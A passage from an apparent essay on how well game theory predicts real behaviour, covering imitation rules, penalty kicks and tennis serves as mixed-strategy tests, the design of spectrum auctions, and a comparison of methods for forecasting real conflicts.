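If the same opponents meet again, a player can use an even simpler rule. *Unbeatable imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) studied "imitate-if-better", which means switching to the opponent's last move if it earned more than one's own. The paper proved that in many symmetric two-player games, hardly any opponent, however clever, can beat an imitator. An earlier version (2010) lists examples, including all symmetric games with two options, competition between two firms, public goods games, arms races and bargaining.

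"Beat" here refers to the difference between the two players' scores. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, suppose an imitator and her opponent are cooperating, and he defects. He gets 5 and she gets 0, so she copies him and defects in the next round. If he then cooperates again, she gets 5 and has no reason to change. He can never get more than 5 points ahead. But she will defect for the rest of the match, and if he does too, both get 1 a round instead of 3. Imitation is a good way to avoid losing, but, as in Axelrod's tournaments, avoiding a loss is a different objective from scoring many points.

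In games like rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit an imitator without limit. An opponent who has just beaten rock with paper knows that the imitator will play paper next. He plays scissors, then rock, and wins every round. Duersch and colleagues proved that imitation can be exploited this way only when the differences between the players' payoffs contain a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

The simulation also contains a cycle when interests are opposed. Level 2 outscores level 1 by 66.1 to −23.5, level 3 outscores level 2 by 73.8 to −39.1, and level 1 outscores level 3 by 18.2 to −1.7. A player who kept switching to whichever of these rules had just done better could lose repeatedly to an opponent who anticipated each switch.

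### Using one rule in many games

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig believe that people use level 1 so often partly because it works. The rules that do well in their simulation are broadly the ones people often use in experiments. This match is weak evidence for their view, since level 1 is also among the easiest rules to apply and people might use it to save effort.

In *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023) proposed that people use the heuristics that best balance expected payoff against mental effort. This implies that people's choices in a new game depend on which games they have played before. In a large experiment with predictions registered in advance, participants used heuristics that had performed well in their earlier games, and the theory accounted for their choices better than existing models.

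If people learn rules this way, they may use a rule in a situation it does not suit. Someone whose experience was mostly of aligned games would have good reason to adopt the joint-total rule, which averages 44.8 in those games but 3.4 in opposed games. A researcher who wants to predict first-time play therefore needs to know something about the players' past experience as well as the game.

A fixed rule can also change what other people do. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, analyse players who apply one rule of thumb to several different games and whose opponents may find out about it. The rule can give such a player a strategic advantage because it works as a commitment. In the ultimatum game, for example, proposers have a reason to offer more to a responder who is known to refuse every low offer. The ten rules could not gain this advantage because no player in the simulation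 knew which rule the other was using. Having a known rule does not always help, since rivals have a reason to use level 2 against a player known for level-1 reasoning.

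## Penalty kicks and tennis serves

If a footballer always put his penalties in the same corner, goalkeepers would soon dive there. The kicker and the goalkeeper both need to be unpredictable, so the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each chooses a side at random in certain proportions. People in laboratory experiments seldom match the equilibrium proportions, but professional athletes come much closer.

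Penalty kicks suit game theory unusually well. They are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and move, so he has to commit when the kicker does. Each player has few options and years of practice, and professionals keep records of their opponents' habits. Penalties meet all of Binmore's conditions for expecting an equilibrium: a simple game, adequate rewards and time to learn.

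The payoffs are also easier to measure than in most games, because there are only two outcomes. A kicker who prefers a goal to a miss wants the highest possible chance of scoring, regardless of how strong that preference is or how he feels about risk. An analyst can therefore use scoring rates as payoffs, without adjusting for any concern the kicker might have about fairness.

### The equilibrium of a penalty kick

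Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is his own left. Palacios-Huerta counted the few kicks down the middle as kicks to the natural side, and found these scoring rates:

| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's natural side |
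|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| **Kick to natural side** | 92.91% | 69.92% |

As in matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Suppose the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side with probability *g*. The kicker's chances of scoring are then

weaker side: 58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 94.97 − 36.67g

natural side: 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g) = 69.92 + 22.99g

These are equal when 25.05 = 59.66g, so g is 41.99%. The kicker should always shoot to his natural side if the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side more often than that, and always to the weaker side if the goalkeeper dives there less often.

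The kicker must choose his own proportions so that the goalkeeper gains nothing by favouring a side. If the kicker chooses the weaker side with probability *k*, he scores 92.91 − 34.61*k* percent of the time when the goalkeeper dives to that side and 69.92 + 25.05*k* percent when he dives to the other. The two rates are equal when *k* = 38.54%.

At these proportions the kicker is guaranteed a scoring rate of 79.6% against any goalkeeper. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player even against an opponent who plays some other strategy, which follows from the minimax theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. However, a kicker who sticks to these proportions gains nothing extra when the goalkeeper makes mistakes.

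The professionals' actual choices were very close to the equilibrium:

| | Equilibrium | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Kicks to the weaker side | 38.54% | 39.98% |
| Dives to the weaker side | 41.99% | 42.31% |

This was not a forecast, since Palacios-Huerta took the scoring rates and the proportions from the same kicks. But nothing forced them to agree.

The theory makes two predictions that researchers can test without knowing the whole table. First, each of a player's options should succeed equally often, since otherwise he should use the better one more. The opponent's choices make these rates equal, so if a kicker scores equally often on both sides, this is evidence that goalkeepers are dividing their dives correctly. Second, a player's choices should not depend on earlier ones, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

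### The first tests on professionals

Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), were the first to test these predictions on professional athletes. They watched recordings of ten important men's tennis matches and noted the direction of 3,026 first serves and who won each point. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Because the chances of winning a point depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, Walker and Wooders treated each match as four separate games, one for each server on each side, for a total of 40.

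Servers won 64% of points when they served to the left and 65% when they served to the right. At the usual 5% level of significance, chance alone should make the two rates look unequal in about two of the 40 games, and they did in one. Walker and Wooders ran the same test on data from a laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 50 people played a simple card game 105 times each. The rates looked unequal for ten of those people, when chance would account for two or three.

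The tennis players' serves matched the second prediction less closely. They changed direction too often, as people usually do when they try to be random. A truly random sequence contains more repeats than most people expect. O'Neill's players switched too often by an even wider margin.

In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian football leagues. Most of the kickers had taken only a few penalties, so the researchers worked out which predictions should still hold when data from different players are combined. One was that kickers should choose the middle more often than goalkeepers stay there, and they did. Support was less certain for the prediction that each kicker should score equally often in every direction he chooses. Among the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, five had scoring rates that differed between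 directions at the 10% significance level, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance.

Palacios-Huerta tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually, each with at least 30 penalties. Success rates differed between the two sides for three of the 42 players at the 5% level, and two showed a pattern in the order of their choices. Chance would produce about two in each case. Unlike the tennis players, the footballers did not switch sides too often, even in shootouts, where penalties follow each other quickly.

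Kickers may also aim for the middle too rarely. In his data, they aimed there 7.5% of the time and scored on about 87% of those kicks, compared with 80% overall. But that was only about a hundred kicks, so the difference could be luck.

A kicker rarely meets the same goalkeeper many times, so Palacios-Huerta had to treat different opponents as if they were the same. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a working paper on a penalty experiment, shows that this can lead researchers to reject equilibrium when the players are following it. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided the problem by having junior players take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents. The results were consistent with the theory, so players may not need a professional career to learn equilibrium play.

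### Why small samples flatter the theory

When a test finds no significant difference between two success rates, the rates may be equal or the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. One kicker in Palacios-Huerta's data scored with 93% of his 14 kicks to one side and 69% of his 26 kicks to the other, yet the gap was not significant at the 5% level.

Combining the players helps, but perhaps less than Palacios-Huerta believed. He calculated that if goalkeepers had simply dived to each side half the time, his combined test on the kickers would have had a 70% chance of detecting it. That seems too high. Against such goalkeepers, kickers would score 76.6% of the time on their weaker side and 81.4% on their natural side, and by a rough calculation, a test with 808 kicks would have only about a 10% chance of detecting this gap. The same method reproduces the 58% chance that Walker and Wooders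 give for detecting a similar mistake by tennis receivers, where the gap is larger and there are almost four times as many observations.

Such a mistake would also make little difference to the players' results. A kicker who faced these goalkeepers and divided his kicks in the usual proportions would score about 79.5% of the time. By always choosing his natural side, he could raise this to 81.4%, which is less than one extra goal in 40 penalties, or several years' worth of kicks. If goalkeepers noticed, his rate would fall to 69.9%. Players therefore have little chance to notice a small departure from equilibrium and little reason to correct it, and researchers have trouble detecting it because it barely affects the results.

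So the early studies are good evidence that professionals do not make large mistakes, but weak evidence that they play the equilibrium exactly. For example, the players in the broader set of tennis matches studied in *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests, but their serves may still have depended on where they had served before and how well those serves had worked.

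### Half a million serves

Researchers can detect smaller mistakes with a much larger sample. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches, which the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye recorded between 2005 and 2009. Simulations suggested that the paper's test had an 85% chance of detecting a gap of less than one percentage point between the two directions in the men's data.

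They found no such gap for men. From the right-hand side of the court, for example, men won 65.0% of points after first serves to the left and 64.7% after first serves to the right. However, the simulations assumed that all receivers make the same mistake. If some guarded the left too much and others the right, their mistakes would partly cancel out and be much harder to detect.

Women's results fit the theory less closely. Their rates from the same side were 57.9% and 56.6%. The test includes a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. For first serves, it rejected the hypothesis of equal rates in about 45% of runs for women and in only one run for men.

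Women's win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver ranked in the top half of the sample, but clearly not when she ranked in the bottom half, even though these weaker receivers were still professionals good enough to play on the main courts. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men face more pressure to play close to equilibrium because the serve matters more in their game. Men win 64% of points on their own serve, compared with 58% for women, and hit about twice as many aces. A man who guards the wrong side too often may lose too many matches to appear in the sample.

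Both men and women changed direction too often. According to the estimates, a man who uses both directions equally and has just served to the right will serve there again about 42% of the time, and a woman 34%. A receiver who knew this could guess a man's next serve correctly 58% of the time and a woman's 66%. Higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no difference among women.

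### Recent evidence against equilibrium

Two recent studies of the best players reach a different conclusion. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) added a third direction, straight at the receiver's body, and let the chance of winning depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went. They found that for most of the leading players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, some directions worked better than others at some stages of a service game (the series of points in which one player serves).

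Anderson and colleagues also calculated how a server could best exploit these differences. They put Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic at 71%, and estimated that better choices of serve direction would raise it to 91.5%. The gain is so large partly because small advantages on each point add up over a game. Increasing the share of points a player wins on serve from 50% to 55% raises the share of service games won from 50% to about 62%.

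The size of these gains is a reason for caution. If all points were alike, Nadal would need to win about 71% of them instead of 59% to reach 91.5% of games, which is a very large improvement for a top player and his coaches to have missed. The calculation also assumes that Djokovic would not adapt. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the strategy, because receivers would eventually learn it. The estimates may also reflect luck rather than skill. To check this, Anderson and colleagues tested the strategy on many randomly altered versions of the estimated chances. But they centred those versions on the estimates they had used to find the strategy, so any luck in the original data would still favour it.

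Their model could also explain why servers switch direction too often. A player may return a serve better if the last one went to the same place, which gives the server a good reason to switch. In that case, the frequent switching could be part of an equilibrium, and the second prediction would need revising.

*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015 and separates ordinary points from those on which the server risks losing the game. Under pressure, most of them used their more successful serves more often and almost stopped serving at the body. Together, the results reject equal win rates and unchanging proportions with 99% confidence. Most of the evidence against equal win rates disappears when all points are pooled, as in earlier studies.

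Under the theory that Walker and Wooders tested, a player should treat every point as if it were the only one. This assumes that serves do not become less effective with use. John Isner's best serve from the left-hand side of the court went wide, and he used it more often on the points that mattered most. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges that saving a serve for those points may be sensible if opponents get used to it. The study also combines matches against different opponents, which produced false rejections in the penalty experiment, although it uses opponents with similar rankings and styles to reduce this risk.

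These disagreements are mostly about which game the players are playing. If the analysis allows two directions and treats all points as identical, top male players are close to equilibrium. If it includes three directions, changing scores and opponents who learn, they may be making mistakes or playing well in a more complicated game. Even in a sport with fixed rules and an undisputed objective, researchers have to decide what counts as a separate option and which points are alike.

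### Does the skill transfer to other games?

If professionals had learned a general ability to randomise, they should also randomise well in unfamiliar games. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in 2008 by having footballers play two card games in a laboratory. One had two options per player and payoffs based on real penalties, and the other was O'Neill's game. Both professional and amateur footballers chose their cards in almost exactly the equilibrium proportions, and their choices appeared independent of earlier ones.

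John Wooders re-analysed the data in 2010 and disagreed. Professionals who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too seldom in the second. This correction brings the totals close to the right proportions, but someone choosing at random would not make it. By this measure, the students in the same study were closer to equilibrium than the professionals.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tried similar games with students and with professional bridge players, poker players and American footballers. None of the groups came close to equilibrium. The 96 poker players who played against each other at the World Series of Poker were no closer than the students. Poker players should have had the best chance, since bluffing well requires randomising and other research has found that online poker players randomise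 successfully. Other poker players did no better against a computer, even after the researchers told them that it would exploit their mistakes.

The footballers' result is less decisive. Only 32 people from three American clubs took part, and they had time to play O'Neill's game but not the one that resembles a penalty. The two teams of researchers also recruited from different leagues. But the wider evidence favours Levitt and colleagues, because neither poker nor bridge players showed any transfer, and a later study found that expert chess players played the centipede game much as students do.

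The skill therefore seems tied to the familiar situation. A penalty taker has learned how goalkeepers behave and which of his own shots go in, so he can play near the equilibrium without knowing what an equilibrium is. His success is poor evidence of how a manager or a general would act in an unfamiliar conflict. When Levitt and colleagues asked the American footballers about the card game, none said unprompted that it reminded him of penalties, and many saw little connection even when the researchers suggested it.

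## Spectrum auctions

Telecoms companies have far less practice at bidding for radio licences than penalty takers have at taking penalties. They seldom take part in spectrum auctions, the rules may be new, and a mistake can cost billions. Yet these auctions are the best-known practical success claimed for game theory, because governments hire game theorists to write the rules. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, reports that auctions designed by theorists had produced sales of more than $100 billion worldwide by the end of 2001. Paul Milgrom helped to design the first American spectrum auctions and later shared a Nobel prize for his work on auctions, so he is well informed but not neutral.

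### Selling one licence

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An ordinary live auction works in much the same way, because bidding stops when the last rival drops out and the winner pays roughly what that rival was willing to pay.

The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy under this rule. Suppose the licence is worth 10 to a bidder. If she wins, she pays the highest rival bid, p, so her own bid affects only whether she wins. Bidding 8 instead of 10 changes the outcome only when p is between 8 and 10, and then she misses a profit of 10 − p. Bidding 12 changes the outcome only when p is between 10 and 12, and then she wins but loses p − 10.

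So she can bid well without guessing how her rivals think, and the licence goes to whoever values it most. But the argument assumes that she knows what the licence is worth to her and doesn't care how much a rival pays. The second assumption can fail even in a laboratory. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe experiments in which bidders stayed in an auction just to push up a competitor's price, at the risk of winning something they did not want.

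### Selling several licences

Honest bidding may not be the best strategy when a bidder wants more than one licence. Suppose a seller has two identical licences and charges the highest losing bid for each, which looks like the natural extension of the second-price rule. Firm A values each licence at 10. Firm B wants only one and values it at 6.

| | A's profit | Seller's revenue | Total value of the licences to their winners |
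|---|---|---|---|
| A bids 10 for both | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A asks for only one | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| A bids 10 for both under Vickrey's rule | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If A bids honestly, it wins both licences. B's 6 is the highest losing bid, so A pays 6 for each and earns 20 − 12 = 8. If A bids for only one, there is no losing bid, so each firm gets a licence free and A earns 10. The second licence would bring A 10 but add 12 to its bill, because bidding for it also raises the price of the first. Economists call this strategy demand reduction. Here it leaves the seller with no revenue, and one licence goes to a firm that values it less.

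A's best bid now depends on B's value, b. Honest bidding earns A 20 − 2b, while asking for one licence earns 10, so honest bidding is better only when b is below 5. A minimum price can restore honest bidding. If b is 6 and the minimum price is r, A earns 8 by bidding for both licences and 10 − r by asking for one, so bidding for both is better for any r between 2 and 6.

Ausubel and Cramton (1998), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, proved that the problem is general. When bidders want several units and all pay the same price per unit, every equilibrium sometimes gives units to bidders who don't value them most. Milton Friedman and Merton Miller, both Nobel laureates, had overlooked this in 1991 when they recommended uniform prices for US government debt on the grounds that buyers could simply bid what they thought it was worth.

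Vickrey had already seen that the one-item result does not extend this way, and he found a rule that does extend it. Under his rule, losing bids from *other* bidders set the price of each unit a bidder wins. In the example, A would pay 6 for one licence and nothing for the other, so it would have no reason to hold back.

Another problem arises when licences are worth more together than apart. Suppose a firm values two neighbouring licences at 10 as a pair but at 2 each alone. To win the pair it may have to bid 5 for each, and if a rival outbids it on one, it has paid 5 for a licence worth 2. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, list this exposure risk among the problems that game theory can help bidders manage. The seller could instead accept bids for packages of licences, but that makes the auction more complicated.

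### New Zealand's separate sales

In 1990 the New Zealand government, on the advice of a consulting firm, sold nearly identical television licences in separate second-price auctions held at the same time. A second-price auction would have been a good way to sell a single licence, but with several on sale, a firm that wanted only one had to guess which to bid for, and a firm that bid for several might win too many.

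Milgrom gives the results for seven of the licences. Sky Network TV won four with bids between NZ$1.1 million and NZ$2.4 million and paid NZ$401,000 for each. The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences, won one and paid NZ$100,000. BCL bid for only one licence and paid NZ$200,000 for it. Some of these firms would have bid for different licences if they had foreseen the prices.

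Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the sales raised NZ$36 million. One firm bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. A student won a small-town television licence with a bid of NZ$5 and paid nothing because nobody else bid.

These stories make the second-price rule look worse than it was. The firm that bid NZ$7 million would probably have bid much less if it had expected to pay its own bid. The sale lacked competition and a minimum price. *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (Crandall, 1998) also found that the country's mobile-phone licences sold for about as much as American ones after adjusting for demographics. The wide range of prices for almost identical licences is better evidence of a bad design. The government then switched to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. This hid the winners' profits from the public but left bidders guessing as before.

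### The American auctions

The United States had long given licences away, first through hearings and later through lotteries. Congress authorised auctions in 1993 and left the design to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC chose a format based mainly on a proposal by Milgrom and Robert Wilson and a similar one by Preston McAfee.

In this format, all the licences are on sale at once. Firms bid in rounds, and after each round everyone sees the highest bid for every licence. Bidding stays open on all of them until a round brings no new bids. A firm that is outbid on one licence can therefore switch to a similar one that has become cheaper, and no longer has to guess in advance which licences will be bargains. Milgrom added an activity rule to stop firms from waiting to see what the others do. For example, a firm that has been bidding for ten licences cannot start bidding for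 eleven late in the auction.

The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million, according to The Economist's *The Nobel prize in economics rewards advances in auction theory*. Ausubel and Cramton found that similar licences sold on average within 0.3% of the mean price for their category, and the five most desirable went for exactly $80 million each. By 1996 seven auctions had raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected.

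Equal prices show that the design had solved New Zealand's guessing problem, but not that the licences went to the right firms, since A and B in the example also pay equal prices when A reduces its demand. Ausubel and Cramton point out that an auction in which identical licences end at the same price creates the same incentive to reduce demand as a uniform-price sale. The low level of resale in the following years is a better sign that the winners valued what they had bought. But Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, estimated that selling four large regional licences would have been more efficient in one of these sales. Milgrom himself says that how the government divides the spectrum into licences can matter even more than the auction rules.

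### Cooperation at the seller's expense

An auction with many open rounds is a kind of repeated game, in which each firm can see what the others have done and retaliate. Axelrod's advice to reciprocate works well for the firms, at the seller's expense.

*What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum, in which each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz for blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million for blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil, the only other serious bidder, bid 20 million for the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, and each firm got half the blocks at the same low price. A T-Mobil manager said there had been no agreement, but that the company had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid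 as an offer.

Firms also used bids to make threats. In an American auction in 1996–97, U.S. West and McLeod were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed sure to win. McLeod understood the last three digits as a warning to stop bidding on lot 378, and it did. It then outbid U.S. West in Iowa, so U.S. West paid nothing for the threat.

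A seller can make such messages harder to send by requiring bids in round numbers and hiding the bidders' names. Larger lots are also harder for firms to divide among themselves. Klemperer thinks these measures help but do not remove the danger.

### The winner's curse

A bidder may also not know what a licence is worth. Suppose it is worth 100 to every firm, and each firm's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 130. The estimates average 100, but the highest one averages 110 with two firms, 120 with five and 125 with eleven. If each firm bids its estimate and the winner pays its bid, the winner will lose 10, 20 or 25 on average. To avoid this loss, known as the winner's curse, a firm has to consider what its estimate would imply about the licence's value if it were the highest.

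The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil industry. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, used it to explain why companies had earned so little on leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They advised companies to bid a smaller share of a lease's estimated value when more rivals were bidding.

In a classroom experiment in 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. John Kagel and Dan Levin found in 1986 that experienced bidders made money in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven. They had learned what to bid in small groups but not why, so their skill did not carry over to larger ones. Bidders can learn the reason from the theory, whereas practice in one setting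 may not teach it.

Milgrom writes that the theory's qualitative predictions have explained bids for oil and gas very successfully. This does not show how much oil companies learned from theorists, because experienced firms could have become cautious on their own.

In 1995, Pacific Telephone wanted the Los Angeles spectrum licence and knew the Californian market better than its rivals did. A rival that outbid a better-informed company would probably have overpaid. According to Klemperer, Pacific Telephone paid a prominent auction theorist to explain this to the industry in seminars, and advertised the point in newspapers in its main competitors' home cities. The licence sold for $26 per head of population, while Chicago's, which analysts thought less valuable, sold for $31. The seminars may have kept the price down, but some strong rivals did not bid for Los Angeles, which would also have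 lowered it.

### The British and Dutch sales of 2000

In 2000 several European countries auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Paul Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, and he compares its auction with the Dutch one held about three months later:

| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for sale | 5 | 5 |
| Existing operators | 4 | 5 |
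| Bidders | 13 | 6 |
| Revenue per person | More than €600 | €170 |

Britain and the Netherlands both used an ascending auction and allowed each firm to win only one licence. Britain reserved at least one licence for a newcomer, which attracted nine newcomers, and the auction raised £22.5 billion. In the Netherlands, the five existing operators could take all five licences. They could outbid a weaker firm at any point, so potential newcomers had little reason to spend money preparing a bid, and some of the strongest potential newcomers made deals with existing operators instead.

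Only one newcomer, Versatel, competed. Another bidder, Telfort, sent it a letter threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding. The government did not investigate, and Versatel dropped out.

Falling enthusiasm for 3G cannot explain the difference, because Germany held its auction after the Dutch one and also raised more than €600 per person. But Britain benefited from going first. Thirteen firms entered its auction and learned how strong their rivals were, and none of the next eight auctions attracted more than seven firms. Some of the Dutch shortfall might therefore have occurred under any rules.

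The comparison is more convincing because Klemperer predicted before the Dutch auction that very few newcomers would enter. He thinks a different format, which he calls Anglo-Dutch, would have worked better. In this format, the price rises until one more bidder remains than there are licences, and the remaining bidders then make final sealed offers. A strong firm does not know how much it must offer to win, so a weaker one has some chance of winning and more reason to enter. Britain had planned to use this format when it expected to sell only four licences, the same as the number of existing operators, but dropped the plan when a fifth became available.

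### Buying licences back from television stations

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC ran a more complicated auction to move spectrum from television to mobile broadband. Stations offered to give up their licences for payment, and phone companies bid for the spectrum this freed. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, report that the phone companies paid $19.6 billion and the stations received $10.1 billion.

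The price offered to stations started high and fell until the FCC could only just clear the spectrum it needed. The owner of a single station had no better strategy than to stay in until the price fell to what the station was worth as a business. The designers' theory assumed that each station had a separate owner, but many owners had several.

Suppose the FCC needs to buy one of three stations in a town, worth 3, 4 and 9 to their owners. With three separate owners, the price falls until the second-cheapest station drops out at 4, and the cheapest sells for 4. If one company owns the two cheapest, it can keep the station worth 4 out of the auction, which is the seller's equivalent of demand reduction. The price then stops at 9, and the company makes a profit of 6 instead of 1.

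Doraszelski and colleagues estimated each station's value and simulated the auction with honest and with strategic owners. Strategic owners raised the total payout by 13.5% for the amount of spectrum the FCC finally cleared, and by 42.4% for its original, larger target. These figures depend on estimated values and on the assumption that owners play an equilibrium, so they do not measure what owners did.

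Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* also describes some direct evidence. Three private equity firms bought 48 stations before the auction, gave up 19 of them in it, mostly at a large profit, and soon afterwards sold 26 others at a loss. These sales fit a plan to hold stations back, although speculators who had simply hoped for higher prices might also have ended up with stations to sell.

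Doraszelski and colleagues still call the auction a triumph of market design. They propose a rule that would stop an owner from withholding a station while offering one that is more important for clearing spectrum. In their simulations, the rule removes 71% to 89% of the extra payout. Weyl (2020), an economist at Microsoft, blames the design for hundreds of millions in private equity profits and a poor result for taxpayers.

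### Who deserves the credit?

*Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) presents the first American spectrum auctions as a case study in applying economic theory. McMillan had advised the FCC, and he and McAfee later wrote that the agency chose an untested format because theorists predicted it would make bidding more competitive and match licences to firms better.

Alexandrova and Northcott reply that there were theoretical arguments on both sides of some of the main design choices. Open bidding reduces the fear of the winner's curse because firms can learn from each other's bids, but it also makes collusion easier, and no model showed which effect was larger. Whether to allow bids for packages of licences depended on how much more the licences were worth together than separately, which nobody knew. No model described the whole auction, with its hundreds of licences, limited budgets and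 inexperienced bidders. McMillan acknowledged that the designers had to use their judgement.

On this account, much of the remaining work took place in laboratory trials. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology, had students bid using the FCC's own software, with values the experimenters had assigned. The effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and even on the equipment. Bidders went too high when they knew their rivals were still in the auction, and they could learn this just from hearing the click of a key. Plott's team later paid the same students to look for ways to wreck the auction.

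The experimenters also compared price movements in the real auction with those in the laboratory, where they knew the bidders' values and could check who should have won. The movements were similar, and Guala explains how the experimenters used this to argue that the real auction was efficient too. The check is ingenious but not strong, since different values could produce similar price movements.

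Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that the auction's success is evidence for the finished package of rules and software, not for the models that inspired it. They compare the designers to a racing team, which needs physics but wins by testing its car. Alvin Roth has also argued that economists who design markets should work like engineers, and Binmore, who led the design of the British auction with Klemperer, describes his own work this way. In *A tale of two auctions*, Nik-Khah (2008) is more sceptical and considers the theorists' own accounts boastful and incomplete.

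The trials show that theory alone could not have produced the American design, but the auctions still provide some evidence for the theory. Vickrey had warned that the one-item result would not extend to uniform-price sales of several items, and Klemperer foresaw the Dutch failure. Those warnings are better evidence than the American success, because so many people adjusted the American design that nobody can say which part made it work. However, the warnings support only fairly simple theory. Klemperer says that auction design is mostly "good elementary economics" and that most of the technical literature is much less useful for it.

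### Changing the rules to fit the model

Northcott and Alexandrova criticise Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma model of the trenches for leaving out much of what happened there. Unlike Axelrod, an auction designer can sometimes change the situation so that a model's false assumption about it becomes true.

Britain's limit of one licence per firm removed demand reduction, because a firm that can win only one licence cannot lower its price by asking for fewer. The simpler theory then applies. Deposits and penalties also help the theory apply, because auction models usually assume that winners pay. In an Australian sale of satellite television licences, bidders could default without penalty. Two of them submitted many different bids for the same licences and later defaulted on the bids they did not like.

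We may therefore learn little from a successful auction design about how people behave where nobody has arranged the rules. A design that works in one country may also fail in another, as the Dutch found when they copied the British auction.

Designers also have much less control over payoffs than over rules. In 2000 Turkey sold two mobile-phone licences one after the other and made the price of the first the minimum price for the second. One firm bid far more for the first licence than it would have been worth with a competitor in the market. No rival would pay that much for the second licence, so it went unsold. The auction followed its rules as written, but the designers had not allowed for how much a firm would pay to keep a competitor out.

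## Forecasting the outcomes of real conflicts

An auction designer knows the rules because she wrote them, but someone forecasting a strike, a takeover or a border dispute must work out from the outside who the players are, what they can do and what they want.

In Sophie Roell's interview *The best books on Game Theory*, Rubinstein said he had never seen a game theorist give advice based on the theory that was more useful than a layman's. He accepts that some theorists give good advice, but attributes this to their being clever and practical. If he is right, a game theorist's good forecast is weak evidence for the theory unless it can be compared with a forecast of the same thing by someone equally capable who didn't use the theory.

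Such comparisons were hard to find. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls asking Adam Brandenburger, co-author of a popular book on game theory in business, whether the theory had led to better decisions or predictions. Brandenburger knew of no studies on the question. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, sent a similar question to 474 addresses he had used to recruit game theorists, and no reply contained substantive evidence.

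### Three ways to forecast six conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) ran a test with six real conflicts, including a protest by Dutch artists over government support, a nurses' pay dispute and an investment decision that divided the managers of British Steel. Forecasters received a description of each conflict, usually with the names changed, and a list of possible decisions. For a dispute between American football players and team owners, the options were a long strike, a medium strike, a short strike or no strike. The players went on strike for most of the season.

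Green wrote to 558 game theorists, of whom 21 took part and made 99 forecasts. Another 290 people, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. A further 933, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each read a description of one role, met the people playing the other roles, and improvised until the group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast.

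Averaged across the six conflicts, the role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Choosing from the lists at random would have been right 27% of the time.

The theorists' lead over the students came mainly from one case, in which a drug company's directors had to decide what to do about a product called Panalba. The theorists were right 84% of the time in that case and the students 34%. It was also the only case that hardly needed game theory, because nobody represented the consumers. Forecasters could guess that the directors would put the company's interests first without working out how another side would react. When Armstrong recalculated the results without Panalba, the theorists' average fell to 28%, the same as chance.

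### Did the test treat game theorists fairly?

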